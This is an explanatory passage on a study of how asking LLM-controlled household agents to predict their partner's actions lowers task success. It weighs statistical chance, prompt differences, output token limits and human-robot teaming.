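Each condition had only one run. Nine of the 15 drops are more than twice their standard error, but smaller ones, such as Gemini's 2.1 points, could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain 15 drops in 16 pairs. If each pair were an independent coin toss, a split this uneven, in either direction, would happen about once in 2,000 times. The pairs aren't fully independent, since they share tasks and models, but repeated runs would mainly make the estimate of the effect's size more precise.

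Differences between the prompts are a more serious concern. The prediction prompt is longer, lists the partner's actions, calls the agents A and B, and uses a different worked example. Any of these differences could lower success even if predicting does no harm.

Partner visibility also makes the prompt longer, yet Gemini and DeepSeek did slightly better with it, so length alone doesn't explain the result well. The list of the partner's actions could confuse the robot, which reads about cleaning and pouring but can't do either. The human can do everything the robot can, so it doesn't have this problem, yet its actions usually became less reliable relative to the robot's when prediction was switched on. Testing this explanation properly would require giving the agents the same list without asking for a prediction.

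The limit on output may matter more. The model can generate at most 250 tokens per decision, whether or not it has to predict. With prediction, those tokens have to cover two complete actions and the reasoning about both agents. The agent's own action comes last, so it is the first to be cut off if the model reaches the limit, and a model that stays within the limit may reason less about its own task. Szlatincsán and colleagues don't report how often responses reached the limit. If they often did, the experiment partly measured the effect of prediction displacing other reasoning. Raising the limit would be a simple way to test this.

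Keeping old predictions in the history could also be harmful. After a dozen decisions, the history may contain a dozen guesses about the partner, most of them wrong under strict scoring. If storing these guesses causes the harm, deleting each one after use might prevent it.

The study also doesn't include a frontier reasoning model, which limits how far the result applies but can't explain the drop in the models it tested. Li and colleagues ran PARTNR without requiring predictions, and o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did slightly better than conventional models. With separate models for the two agents and hidden objects, o3-mini completed 92% of tasks, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. A model that reasons at length might predict more accurately, ignore its bad predictions or already consider its partner when necessary. But a more capable model won't necessarily avoid the problem, since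 DeepSeek V3.2 did best of the four models at the tasks and usually had the largest drop when predicting.

The partner in these tests was another language model. Chang and colleagues had people work with robots controlled by language models, and the teams completed 91% or 92% of tasks because the people adapted to the robots' mistakes. A person would probably notice a plant left in the hallway and move it. Premature commitment might then barely affect the success rate but leave the person with more to do. People in Chang and colleagues' study already took longer with a robot's help than alone. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that a household robot treat its prediction as a hypothesis and confirm it by observation before acting.
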